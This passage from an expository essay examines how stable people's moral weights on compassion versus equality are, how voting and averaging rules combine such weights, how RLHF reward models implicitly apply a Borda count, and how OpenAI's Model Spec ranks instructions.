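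People took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the reason. They answered more consistently when their own fitted weights put the two patients further apart, with a correlation of 0.43 on the divisive pairs. Someone with constant weights and a little random error would behave this way. This is a problem for researchers, because the near-ties that reveal the most about a person's weights also get the least reliable answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) therefore warns that methods that choose each question based on earlier answers depend on how variable those answers are.

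Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person in different sessions agreed 80 per cent of the time, and models of different people agreed 73 per cent of the time. The figures are close, but they aren't directly comparable. The researchers fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, but fitted the models of the same person to single sessions of about 60 answers. Models fitted to fewer answers are less accurate, so they will disagree even if the person hasn't changed. Even for a simulated chooser who followed fixed rules without error, the models agreed only 89 per cent of the time. The remaining gap between 80 and 89 per cent could reflect changing weights, as the researchers conclude, but constant weights with random error would also produce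 a gap.

A larger experiment gives better evidence of real change. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed 404 people's choices about which patient should get a kidney, made in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, participants departed from their usual answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the patients' eight features favoured the same patient, and less so when the features were evenly split.

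Models of the same person agreed slightly less when more time had passed between sessions (correlation −0.12). For the 153 participants whose answers and models were both unsteady, a model trained on one session usually became less accurate on later questions. Random error alone would keep accuracy low but flat, so some people's weights do seem to drift. Keswani and colleagues also report that the importance these participants gave to each feature shifted more and more over the sessions. That is much weaker evidence, because the measure is a running total of changes, so it can't fall even for someone who answers at random.

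The steadier participants also changed, but by relying on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them or got tired. Keswani and colleagues would want an AI system to follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but they concede that no one can tell the two apart from choices alone. Over two weeks, most of the instability looks like error on close calls, and some looks like drift in a minority of participants. None of these experiments followed people for months or years, and none set suffering directly against equality.

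### What a label can do

The Trade-Off Game tests how much wording alone can change a choice. In the current version, a player chooses how to divide money among three people, including themselves. The equal option gives each person 13 cents. The other option, which researchers call efficient, gives the player and a second person 13 cents each and the third person 23. Choosing the equal option is a form of levelling down, because it gives the third person less and nobody more.

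In *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice*, 784 Americans played this game under one of four labels, each attached to one option while the other had only a number. Two labels favoured efficiency by calling the efficient option "be generous" or the equal option "be ungenerous". The other two favoured equality by calling the equal option "be fair" or the efficient option "be unfair". When the label favoured efficiency, 69 per cent chose the efficient option, compared with 40 per cent when it favoured equality. At least 29 in every hundred people would therefore have chosen differently if only the label had changed. Labels that praised one option shifted choices about as much as labels that condemned the other.

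Labels and other people's opinions can both make people more likely to choose equality. In *The effect of nudging personal and injunctive norms*, Human and Capraro (2020) found that calling the two options "fair" and "unfair" raised the share choosing the equal option from 39 to 61 per cent. In a second experiment, with smaller sums, the same labels raised it from 33 to 52 per cent. It rose to 49 per cent when the options had neutral names but players learned that nine out of ten earlier participants considered equal payoffs morally right.

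Using both cues together had no more effect than using one. When the cues conflicted, because the equal option was called "fair" but nine out of ten people supposedly favoured the largest total, players split between the two options. Human and Capraro suggest that some people want to do what is right by whatever standard is available, and have to choose between standards only when they conflict.

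This could mean that the stable trait is a readiness to do the right thing, and that the weight a person puts on equality depends on what seems right. *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice* supports this reading. Players who picked whichever option was labeled moral also tended to give away more of their own money in a dictator game.

The game is a limited measure of how people weigh compassion against equality. Nobody suffers in it, and a few cents may give people too little reason to resist a suggestion. The player is also one of the people being paid, and anyone who chooses the efficient option ends up 10 cents behind another person. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, even a slight dislike of being behind makes the equal option better. Labels might have more or less influence on a choice between strangers in pain.

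### A difference that mostly outlasts the label

If people have personal weights, those who favour equality more than others do under one label should also do so under another. *Gender differences in the equity-efficiency trade-off* (Capraro, 2019) allows a rough check for groups. It pooled 5,056 decisions by Americans from 23 versions of the game and found that women chose the equal option more often than men, by 0.31 in log-odds, the scale on which the logit rule is linear. If the two groups together split evenly between the options, about 54 per cent of women and 46 per cent of men would choose the equal one.

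The gender gap was 0.46 when the label favoured equality, 0.28 with neutral names and 0.22 when the label favoured efficiency. The last figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.48, so on its own it doesn't quite establish a gap. The gap had the same direction under every kind of label, but the three figures did not differ significantly from one another, so we can't tell whether it really shrank. The gap didn't depend on whether the efficient option paid the player more.

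For comparison, the move from 40 to 69 per cent under the opposite labels is about 1.2 in log-odds, four times the overall gender difference. The label a player saw therefore predicts the choice better than the player's gender does. A gap between two group averages can persist even if many individuals within each group swap choices.

### When the chooser has something at stake

A person's rank in the distribution can also change how they treat others. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 55 participants always started in second place out of three. They could accept or reject a more equal division between the other two. The new division never changed the participant's own points, but it sometimes changed their rank. Participants rejected 35 per cent of the proposals that would have moved them down, compared with 17 per cent of those that would have moved them up or left them second.

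The average combines three groups who chose differently. Twelve participants hardly ever rejected a more equal division, regardless of how it changed anyone's rank. Another fifteen rejected 75 per cent of the proposals that would have put them last, and paid little attention to whether the other two people changed places. The remaining twenty-eight were reluctant to reverse the others' ranks, but only when their own rank was safe. How stable the weights are therefore seems to vary between people, though groups this small could easily differ in another sample.

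Participants also took longer to answer when a proposal would reverse the others' ranks, even when the reversal did not affect how often they rejected it. Perhaps they still cared about the reversal but cared more about their own rank. If so, the weight on rank reversal could be constant, and a model would only need another term for the chooser's own rank.

Harm aversion can depend on whether causing harm earns money or reduces a loss. In the shock task that Yu and colleagues describe, people typically require more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves. Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, gave 80 people that task and a second version in which more shocks meant losing less money rather than gaining more. Participants were more averse to harming the stranger than themselves in the gain version, but this difference disappeared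 in the loss version. If people had one fixed level of harm aversion for strangers and another for themselves, the gap should have been the same in both versions.

The change was in how much more the stranger's shocks counted than the participant's own. The usual explanation for such results, that losing money hurts more than gaining it pleases, doesn't fit, because it would make money matter more whoever received the shocks. A second experiment, with 46 people, suggests another explanation. After a placebo, participants were more likely to see the task as harming someone when they stood to gain money than when they were avoiding a loss. After oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, they saw both versions as harmful, and the extra aversion to shocking strangers returned in the loss version. They did not become gentler overall, because oxytocin also made them choose the more painful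 option more often.

In the first experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people who more readily accepted harm for a greater good showed less extra concern for the stranger, and this relationship did not differ significantly between gains and losses. But when the researchers isolated how strongly participants responded to the shocks, the relationship was clear only for gains. Roets and colleagues also found that people treated bonuses and penalties differently, so anyone who measures a weight should at least record which was at stake.

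Choices in economic games correlate only weakly with social behaviour outside the laboratory. *Variability in repeated economic games* describes a review by Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez that found a correlation of just 0.14. When Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez tested the same people in both settings, the correlation was 0.03. These games mostly measure generosity and trust rather than the balance between compassion and equality, and a single act in the field depends on many passing circumstances. Even so, a weight measured in a game may not describe what a person does elsewhere.

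### Different values or a different starting point

Two groups can give different answers even if they value everything alike. *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* argues this about British and Chinese students. These students faced dilemmas in which they could save a person or group from death only by causing the death of another who was otherwise safe. The researchers predicted their choices using earlier ratings from American students, who had rated how much they valued various people, such as a nun, a soldier or a terrorist, compared with a chimpanzee worth 1,000 points.

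They modelled each decision as a walk between two boundaries, "act" and "do nothing". At each step, noisy evidence about which option is more valuable moves the person towards one boundary, and the person chooses when they reach it. Someone with a bias starts closer to one side. If the two options are equally valuable, steps in either direction are equally likely, and in a simple walk of this kind

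P(do nothing) = (1 + s) / 2

where s is how far along the path from the middle to the "do nothing" boundary the person starts. For the Chinese students, the best-fitting s was 0.57, which gives a 79 per cent chance of doing nothing. In one British experiment it was 0.10, which gives 55 per cent, and in another the researchers could leave the bias out. When the options differ greatly in value, the starting point matters less.

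Once the model included this bias, the American ratings explained 93 per cent of the variation in average Chinese choices and response times, compared with 32 per cent without it. This is good evidence that reluctance to intervene can look like a difference in values, but weaker evidence that the values are universal. The lists ranged from rapists to police officers, whom few cultures would rank differently. The model also described averages over 39 Chinese and 32 or 58 British students, so individuals within each group could have had quite different values. And the bias in the model might itself be a moral conviction that causing a death is worse than allowing one.

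The bias against intervening can't explain why volunteers disagree about the cold-water choice, which has no "do nothing" option. It could matter a great deal in policy, though. If a hospital already divides its nurses equally, people who dislike intervening will tend to keep that arrangement, and a survey might record them as egalitarians. Researchers can check by asking another sample the same question with the unequal arrangement as the starting point. If that sample prefers to keep the unequal arrangement, the first sample was favouring the status quo rather than equality. The first version of the Trade-Off Game had a related flaw, because the option with the moral label always required players to change the initial division.

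### A mixed account

Neither fixed weights nor weights that each case sets afresh can easily explain all this. A middle position would split the weight that a person shows on a given occasion into four parts:

weight = m + p + q + e

Here m is the usual weight in that setting, which a label might raise or lower for everyone. p is the person's lasting lean, q is how this person in particular responds to this setting, and e is passing error. Defenders of personal weights expect p to account for most of the differences between people, while defenders of case-dependent weights expect q to. A large m is compatible with both views.

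Retests in a single setting can't distinguish between them. If p, q and e are independent and have variances P, Q and E across people, the correlation between two measurements in the same setting is (P + Q) / (P + Q + E). Between two settings with the same total variance, it is P / (P + Q + E). With the invented values P = 50, Q = 20 and E = 30, the correlations are 0.7 and 0.5. With P = 10, Q = 60 and E = 30, they are 0.7 and 0.1. A researcher who repeated the same questions a week later would find both groups equally stable, but the first group would be much more predictable in a new setting.

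The retest correlations of about 0.7 for moral dilemmas therefore don't settle the main question. The effect of labels shows that m can change a lot, and the gender difference suggests that p isn't zero. The three groups in the rank experiment suggest that q matters too, because the same change in their own position affected some people strongly and others not at all. A mixed account fits these results better than either extreme, but nobody yet knows how large each part is for compassion and equality.

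The Trade-Off Game could help measure how stable a person's weights are. In the label experiments, each player saw only one set of labels, so the results show how far the average choice moved but not whether the players who were most egalitarian under one set would also be most egalitarian under the other. Researchers could give each player many versions of the game with different amounts, then repeat them a week later with the same labels for half the players and the opposite labels for the rest. If the correlation between players' weights in the two weeks were nearly as high with opposite labels as with the same ones, a person's weight could still be useful even if the labels changed many of their choices.

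## Ways of combining different people's weights into one rule

A hospital that treats thousands of people can't follow everyone's weights at once, so it has to combine them into one rule. It would have to do this even if it could measure each person's weight exactly and people's answers didn't change from week to week. There are several reasonable ways to combine the weights, and they can lead to different choices.

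Suppose that pain can fall on three patients in three ways. Under P, one patient has 6 minutes of pain and the others have none. Under Q, the patients have 4, 2 and 1 minutes. Under R, each has 3. Three judges, Dora, Emil and Fay, score each option as

total pain + e × gap

where the gap is the difference between the most and the least pain that any patient suffers, and e is the judge's weight on equality. Lower scores are better.

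| Option | Total | Gap | Dora (e = 0.1) | Emil (e = 0.2) | Fay (e = 1.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P (6, 0, 0) | 6 | 6 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 15 |
| Q (4, 2, 1) | 7 | 3 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| R (3, 3, 3) | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Dora and Emil like P best and R least, and Fay ranks them in the opposite order. P is best for anyone with an e below one third, R for anyone above two thirds, and Q for anyone in between.

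If the judges vote, P beats each alternative by two to one. P also wins if the hospital uses the median weight, 0.2. But if it uses the mean weight, 0.6, the scores are 9.6 for P, 8.8 for Q and 9 for R, so the hospital would choose Q, which no judge ranks first.

The hospital might instead try to avoid upsetting any judge too much. A judge's regret for an option is how much worse it scores than that judge's favourite. P would give Fay a regret of 6. The largest regret is Fay's 2.5 under Q and Dora's 2.4 under R, so the hospital would choose R to minimise the largest regret.

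Nobody likes Q best, but all three judges should prefer it to drawing lots to decide whose favourite to follow, provided they judge a gamble by its average score. The draw would select P two times in three and R one time in three, giving an expected total of 7 and an expected gap of 4. Q has the same total and a gap of only 3.

The mean has a different weakness because it rewards exaggeration. If Fay claimed an e of 1.8, the mean would rise to 0.7 and the hospital would choose R. Exaggerating wouldn't help Fay under the median, which stays at 0.2 whether Fay's weight is 1.5 or 1,500. For the same reason, the median doesn't reflect how strongly a minority disagrees.

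### Why the average depends on the unit

Because only the relative size of a person's weights affects their choices, the hospital could instead fix everyone's weight on the gap at 1 and average their weights on total pain. Dora's weights of 1 on total pain and 0.1 on the gap become 10 and 1. Emil's weight on total pain becomes 5 and Fay's 0.67, so the mean is 5.22. P now scores 37.3, Q 39.6 and R 47, so P wins, even though each judge's preferences are the same as before.

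The mean moved because a different judge now has the largest number. Fay's 1.5 pulled the first mean towards equality, and Dora's 10 pulls the second towards low total pain. A mean weight of 5.22 on total pain corresponds to an e of 0.19, far below 0.6.

The result depends on whether the weight on total pain or the weight on equality is set to the same value for every judge. Fixing the weight on total pain assumes that a minute of it matters equally to every judge, so Fay must care 15 times as much as Dora about the gap. If the weight on equality is fixed instead, a minute of gap is assumed to matter equally to everyone, and Dora must care 15 times as much as Fay about total pain. Their choices are consistent with both assumptions. Measuring pain in seconds rather than minutes would not change the result, because it would multiply the total and the gap by the same amount.

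The hospital could also rescale each judge's scores so that their favourite option gets 0 and their least favourite gets 1. This table shows which option wins with each yardstick:

| Rule | Total pain matters equally to all | The gap matters equally to all | Each judge's scores run from 0 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | P | P | P |
| Lowest sum of scores | Q | P | Q |
| Smallest largest regret | R | P | Q |

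In the first two columns, choosing the option with the lowest sum of scores gives the same answer as using the mean weight. The yardstick affects every rule except the majority vote, because the majority vote uses only each judge's ranking of the options.

Scores from 0 to 1 give every judge a similar say, but they depend on which options are available. If the hospital adds an option that gives each patient 10 minutes of pain, all three judges rank it last, but the winner under the regret rule changes from Q to R. This happens because the differences between P, Q and R now take up only a small share of each judge's scale, and that share varies between judges.

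The geometric mean, here the cube root of the three weights multiplied together, gives an e of 0.31 whichever of the two values is used as the yardstick, so P narrowly wins. But if a single judge had an e of 0, the group's weight on equality would also be 0, however much the others cared about it.

Economists call this difficulty the problem of interpersonal comparison. Fay might prefer R out of strong concern for equality or relative indifference to pain. Asking the judges to rate their concern from 1 to 10 wouldn't solve this, because one person's 8 may represent the same level of concern as another's 5.

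### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under two conditions, a group's score must be a weighted sum of its members' scores, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any choice. The first condition is that the members and the group all choose between gambles as if comparing average scores. The second is that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are, and prefers one whenever they all do.

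Harsanyi was mainly concerned with people's own welfare, but the same mathematics applies to judges who score how other people fare. If the hospital multiplies Dora's, Emil's and Fay's scores by k₁, k₂ and k₃ and adds them up, the group's weight on equality is

e = (0.1k₁ + 0.2k₂ + 1.5k₃) / (k₁ + k₂ + k₃)

With all three multipliers at 1, e is 0.6 and Q wins. With multipliers of 10, 5 and 0.67, e is 0.19 and P wins. These two values of e are the averages from before. If Fay's score counts double and the others count once, e is 0.825 and R wins.

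The theorem therefore limits the hospital to a weight between 0.1 and 1.5 but doesn't determine which one. To choose the multipliers, someone has to decide how strongly each judge cares compared with the others, or that all judges should have equal influence in some particular sense.

Some people also reject the condition on gambles. The economist Peter Diamond objected that a group may care about fair chances. If one of two patients must suffer and the group considers both outcomes equally bad, tossing a coin is no better than picking a patient under a rule that adds up scores. Many people who value equality would rather toss the coin.

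### Arrow's theorem

Voting avoids these comparisons because it uses only rankings, but it has its own limits. Kenneth Arrow, another economist, proved around 1950 that when there are at least three options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking and also meet these conditions:

- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two.
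- No single member's ranking always decides the group's.

Majority voting meets all three conditions but doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose the judges are Emil, Hana (whose e is 0.6) and Gus, who treats equality as all or nothing. Gus likes R best because it is perfectly equal, but he thinks that if the patients are going to be unequal anyway, the hospital should keep the total low.

| Judge | Best | Middle | Worst |
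| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emil | P | Q | R |
| Hana | Q | R | P |
| Gus | R | P | Q |

Two of the three judges prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P. Whatever the hospital chooses, a majority would rather have something else. Political scientists call this a Condorcet cycle.

Dora, Emil and Fay can't produce a cycle, because they use the same formula and differ only in e. For any two options, either all three agree or a break-even value of e separates those who prefer one from those who prefer the other. Emil, the median judge, is therefore always in the majority, and the group's ranking is the same as his. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, which covers methods that must work for every possible set of rankings, including sets that contain a ranking like Gus's. He puts Q last, which no one using the formula would do.

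Majority voting therefore works well if people disagree about only one weight. The cold-water experiment suggests they may also differ in how much excess pain they accept for one person, and others may have vetoes or treat equality as Gus does. Majority voting can then produce cycles.

Another voting method, the Borda count, always produces a ranking, but it breaks Arrow's second condition. With three options, each judge gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Dora, Emil and Fay together give P 4 points, Q 3 and R 2.

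If the judges also rank two new options, with burdens of (4, 3, 1) and (4, 3, 2), Q wins, even though no judge has changed their mind about P and Q. Each new option is worse than Q for at least one patient and better for nobody, so all three judges rank both below Q. With five options, a judge's favourite gets 4 points, and the totals are now 8 for P and 9 for Q. The new options helped Q because Dora and Emil rank them below both P and Q, while Fay ranks them below Q but above P.

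Judges can also manipulate the Borda count by lying. If Dora pretended to rank Q last of the five, Q would drop to 6 points and P would win.

### A dial from the majority to the outlier

Computer scientists who want AI systems to reflect many people's values have proposed a method that lets the user choose among several of these rules. In Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, the group's value system is the one that lies closest to its members' value systems, and a parameter p determines what counts as close. For a single weight, the method looks for the x that minimises

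|e₁ − x|ᵖ + |e₂ − x|ᵖ + |e₃ − x|ᵖ

When p is 1, every unit of distance counts the same, and the answer is the median. Larger values of p make long distances count for more. When p is 2, the answer is the mean. As p approaches infinity, only the judge furthest from the result matters, so the answer lies halfway between the two extremes.

| p | Group's e | Option chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | P |
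| 2 | 0.6 | Q |
| 3 | 0.71 | R |
| Infinity | 0.8 | R |

Lera-Leri and colleagues call the result at p = 1 utilitarian and the result at p = ∞ egalitarian, because the egalitarian result protects the worst-off member of society. Here "worst-off" means the judge whose values are furthest from the consensus, not the patient in the most pain. If the three judges' weights were 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8, the combined weight at p = 1 would be 0.7, and the rule would choose R. At p = ∞ it would be 0.45, and the rule would choose Q, which raises the heaviest burden from 3 minutes to 4.

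The dial doesn't solve the problem of units either. If the hospital fixes the weight on equality at 1 and combines people's weights on total pain, P wins at every setting from 1 to infinity.

Lera-Leri and colleagues tested the method on 795 residents of a Dutch municipality who had taken part in a consultation on energy policy, using their answers to estimate how each resident ranked five values. At p = 1, two values tied for first place and the other three tied behind them. At p = 2, one of the top two ranked first alone. At p = infinity, the setting meant to protect minorities, all five tied in the middle, which gave a policymaker no guidance. This setting takes the halfway point between the highest and lowest positions on each value, and a population that large is likely to include someone at each end of the scale.

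The researchers also combined 34 countries' views on religiosity and permissiveness, using data from the European Values Study. When they weighted countries equally, religiosity was preferred at all four reported settings of p. When they weighted countries by population, the preference changed between p = 2 and p = 3. When p is infinite, population makes no difference because the formula depends only on the most extreme views.

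The method can also combine people's interpretations of a value, but this is risky when the interpretations conflict. In *Finding our common moral values*, Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) give the example of two people who both rank security first, although one thinks it requires widespread gun ownership and the other strict gun control. The combined system will still put security first, but its idea of security may match neither person's. The same could happen with equality if one judge measures the gap between patients and another asks whether each patient got the same chance of relief. Abia and colleagues also say that the method's designers did not study its formal properties. Lera-Leri and colleagues do, however, cite earlier work on some properties of the underlying formula, such as whether it treats all members alike.

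### One number for health policy

Health economists already turn the public's views on equality into a single number. In *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016) gave people much the same choices between health programmes as the later Dutch survey did. The richest fifth of the population started at 74 years of healthy life and the poorest fifth at 62. The point at which a person stopped choosing the more equal programme showed how averse they were to inequity.

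The researchers expressed this as a parameter, ε, in a formula by the economist Anthony Atkinson. For groups of equal size, a small health gain to the poorest fifth counts for

(health of the richest fifth / health of the poorest fifth)^ε

times as much as the same gain to the richest fifth. The median ε among 244 respondents was 10.95, so the weight was (74/62)^10.95, or about 7.

Robson and colleagues couldn't use the mean, because anyone who cares only about the worst-off group has an infinite ε, and one such person would make the mean infinite. Another 27 per cent of respondents would have the poorest fifth give up health gains to narrow the gap, a preference so egalitarian that no value of ε can describe it. The median can still include them, because calculating it only requires placing them at the top of the order. At the other end, 16 per cent preferred to give more to the rich even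 when that lowered the total.

The median is even less typical in the United States. *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson, 2026) asked similar questions there. The median weight was 7.2, almost the same as in England, but 33 per cent of respondents favoured the rich and 41 per cent were strict egalitarians. Only 35 of the 440 people in the analysis gave answers that matched the median.

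People's answers can be averaged if they are measured in the years of total health people would give up for equality. On this scale, the American answers run from −1.5 to 5.5 years and average about 2.4, which corresponds to a weight of roughly 2.5. The mean is much lower than the median partly because the survey's questions stopped at 5.5 years, which limited how much the most egalitarian respondents could raise the mean.

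The American figure also depends on which respondents are included. Shimamoto and colleagues left out more than half of the 965 people surveyed because their answers didn't fit any consistent pattern. Of those who remained, the 104 who spent longest on the questionnaire had a median weight of only 2.6. They may have thought harder about the questions, or they may have differed from the others to begin with.

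Estimates from different studies vary even more. McNamara, Holmes and colleagues (2019), in *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, reviewed 15 British studies and found weights from 1, which means no aversion to inequality, up to 166, with one study's range extending to infinity. The reviewers got 166 by applying one study's median ε of 28.9 to healthy lives of 74 and 62 years. That study had asked about groups with life expectancies of 78 and 73, and at that smaller gap the same ε gives a weight of only 6.8. Much of the apparent disagreement between this study and the English survey may therefore come from the formula, which makes the weight grow very quickly as the gap widens.

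These numbers can change decisions. Robson and colleagues apply theirs to two ways of reminding people to attend bowel cancer screening. Sending reminders to everyone would gain 4,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, each equivalent to one year in full health) per 100,000 people, while targeting the poorest areas would gain 3,850. The targeted programme is better if ε is above 8, so it would be chosen at the English median of 10.95 but not at 4.5, the value for the slowest American respondents.

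Policy evaluations have used very different values of ε. *Efficiency and equity of community-based falls prevention pathways* uses 11, based on the English survey. *Medicaid Expansion Among Nonelderly Adults and Cardiovascular Disease*, an American study, uses 0.5 because the right value is uncertain. *The Conventional Cost‐Effectiveness and Distributional Cost‐Effectiveness of Semaglutide for Obesity Treatment* reports that the United States has no established value and that earlier literature suggests 0.5 to 3. At the gap in the American survey, where healthy lives last 72 and 58 years, an ε of 0.5 would give a weight of about 1.1, and an ε of 3 would give about 1.9. Choosing a value as low as 0.5 because of uncertainty therefore comes close to ignoring inequality.

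The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, has decided against using such a number. Its *Support document* (2025) tells analysts not to apply inequality aversion weights to QALYs. NICE's *Health inequalities modular update consultation* (2025) explains that the relevant considerations vary too much between cases and that studies have produced very different weights. NICE's committees may instead accept a higher price for a treatment that substantially reduces health inequality.

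One respondent to the consultation called this an implicit form of weighting. NICE disagreed, saying that committees don't apply a fixed number. Both are partly right, because a committee that would normally pay at most £30,000 per QALY but accepts £36,000 for a treatment that helps deprived patients values those QALYs 1.2 times as highly, though it may use a different ratio next time. There are few examples so far. NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026) lists two treatments for which companies had submitted numerical evidence on inequality since the new guidance. The committee thought that one, for cervical cancer, could reduce health inequalities, and that the other would have a negligible effect.

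### Training an AI model as a vote

Developers of AI chatbots also combine people's values, often without choosing a rule for doing so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the response they prefer from each pair they are shown. Developers train a reward model to score responses in a way that fits these choices, then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. They typically fit the reward model using the logit rule, as though one slightly inconsistent person had made all the comparisons.

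Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on comparisons made by many people with different values ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average chance of winning a comparison with another response. The proof assumes unlimited data, that every pair is equally likely to come up, and that the model can give any score to any response.

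To see why this happens, suppose that Dora, Emil and Fay each compare P, Q and R many times without error. P beats Q, P beats R and Q beats R, each in two thirds of comparisons. In the best-fitting model, each option's predicted win rates must have the same sum as its actual win rates. Raising an option's score raises all its predicted win rates, so the option that wins most often on average must have the highest score. The fitted scores are about 0.47 for P, 0 for Q and −0.47 for R.

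If the comparisons also included (4, 3, 1) and (4, 3, 2), Q would get the highest score, as it did in the Borda count. A developer could therefore change which response wins just by adding poor responses to the training data.

Rankings also don't show how strongly people feel. If Fay's e were 0.68 instead of 1.5, every comparison would come out the same, but the mean weight would favor P rather than Q. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons like these. A method can recover it in some cases, such as when people's disagreements are equally large and follow the same pattern for every response.

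They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 point of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, and 20 per cent gain 10. Mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2 points, but four users in five prefer the answer without it, so a chatbot trained on their comparisons learns to leave it out.

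The same thing can happen with values instead of people. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which people had judged some responses on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher 52 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25 per cent for the model trained on both.

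Their remedy is a model that learns a range of possible scores for each response, with a wider range when people or criteria disagree. When responses were judged by the bottom of their ranges, the better of two versions preferred the harmful response 13 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent without this caution. This method is closer to giving each value a veto than to averaging them fairly, and applying it to every disagreement would favour bland responses.

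### What later work found

Several later papers confirm the link to the Borda count. Two of them, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), confirm it for training without a penalty for moving away from the original model. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, examine how far the result can fall short of the best average utility. Unlike the judges above, the people in their model sometimes choose the option they like less, more often when their preference is weak.

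Such mistakes are useful because their frequency indicates how strongly people feel. Suppose that Dora, Emil and Fay follow the logit rule with a consistency of 1. Dora and Emil only slightly prefer P to Q, so they choose P about 67 and 60 per cent of the time. Fay strongly prefers Q and chooses P only 3 per cent of the time. Q now beats P in 57 per cent of comparisons and has the highest Borda count, as it would under the mean weight. This works only if all the judges are equally consistent. If Dora were simply more careful than the others, her choices would wrongly suggest a stronger preference, so we would still need to compare people, this time on their consistency.

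Gölz and colleagues also show that people's mistakes give only partial information about their preferences. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, each person makes one comparison, and people choose the best possible option over the worst 99.3 per cent of the time. For some populations, no training method can then guarantee more than about 40 per cent of the best achievable average utility. Standard training can do much worse than this when developers limit how far the chatbot may move from the original model, as they usually do.

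An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback comes close to the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat in a vote, which works even when majority preferences form a cycle. With Emil, Hana and Gus, it would choose P, Q and R a third of the time each. With Dora, Emil and Fay choosing without error, it would always pick P, so a better worst-case guarantee doesn't mean that a minority sometimes gets its way.

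Cycles are a more basic problem for an ordinary reward model. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) analyses a case with the same win rates as the vote by Emil, Hana and Gus, where P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each two thirds of the time. To fit the first two results, the model must score P above Q and Q above R, but then it can't score R above P. The best it can do is give all three the same score.

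The cycle never arises in a reward model that can't tell some of the options apart. Dong and colleagues prove that a model that distinguishes more finely between responses loses less information but may also expose more disagreements that no set of scores can fit. In their experiments, models with an intermediate amount of detail often fitted best. If a model fits poorly, the developer may therefore need a different way of handling disagreement rather than a more detailed model.

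Pooled comparisons can also hide how judges disagree. Suppose the judges are Dora, Gus and someone with an e of 0.4, who ranks Q first, P second and R last. As with Dora, Emil and Fay, P beats Q, P beats R and Q beats R, each in two thirds of comparisons. But Q is now one judge's favourite, and nobody ranks P last. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and others that pairwise comparisons can't identify the types of people who made them, and that researchers need people to rank at least three responses at a time.

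Developers can use rules other than the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of training on preferences implies some collective decision rule, so a developer can choose the rule deliberately. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy that giving some comparisons more weight in training can make the scores follow majority preferences when these are consistent. In the worked example with all five options, that change would make P win instead of Q.

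## What an AI specification should do when people weigh values differently

A chatbot trained on people's comparisons learns a decision rule that nobody has to write down. Developers also write down how they want their models to behave, then train and test the models against that text. Anthropic calls the document for its Claude models a constitution, and OpenAI calls the one for the models behind ChatGPT the Model Spec. Anyone who writes such a document has to decide what a model should do when two values in it conflict.

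Suppose the health service with too few nurses asks an AI model how to assign them. Under policy C, all the nurses work in the city, and patients suffer 800 hours of pain a day, three quarters of it in the countryside. Under policy E, everyone suffers equally, but the total is 1,000 hours. The model's developer knows that people who value both compassion and equality will disagree about which policy is better.

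### How OpenAI ranks instructions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by who gave them. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's system instructions come next, then those of developers who build products on the model, then those of users. Guidelines come last, and a model may set one aside when the context suggests the user would want it to. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date this order to September 2025 and list no change to it in revisions up to August 2026.

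If the developer of a hospital app has told the model to minimise total pain, and a manager asks it to equalise pain instead, the model follows the developer's instruction. Ranking the developer above the manager doesn't determine whether compassion matters more than equality.

Without instructions, the model follows its defaults. On most moral questions, it should present the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. It should take a stance on fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, and on questions with no real moral ambiguity. For example, it should answer "yes" when a user asks whether misgendering one person would be okay if it stopped a nuclear war. Reasonable people disagree on the nursing question, so the model would give the manager the arguments for each policy. In one of the document's examples, the model flips an imaginary coin when a user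 insists that it pick a side in a debate.

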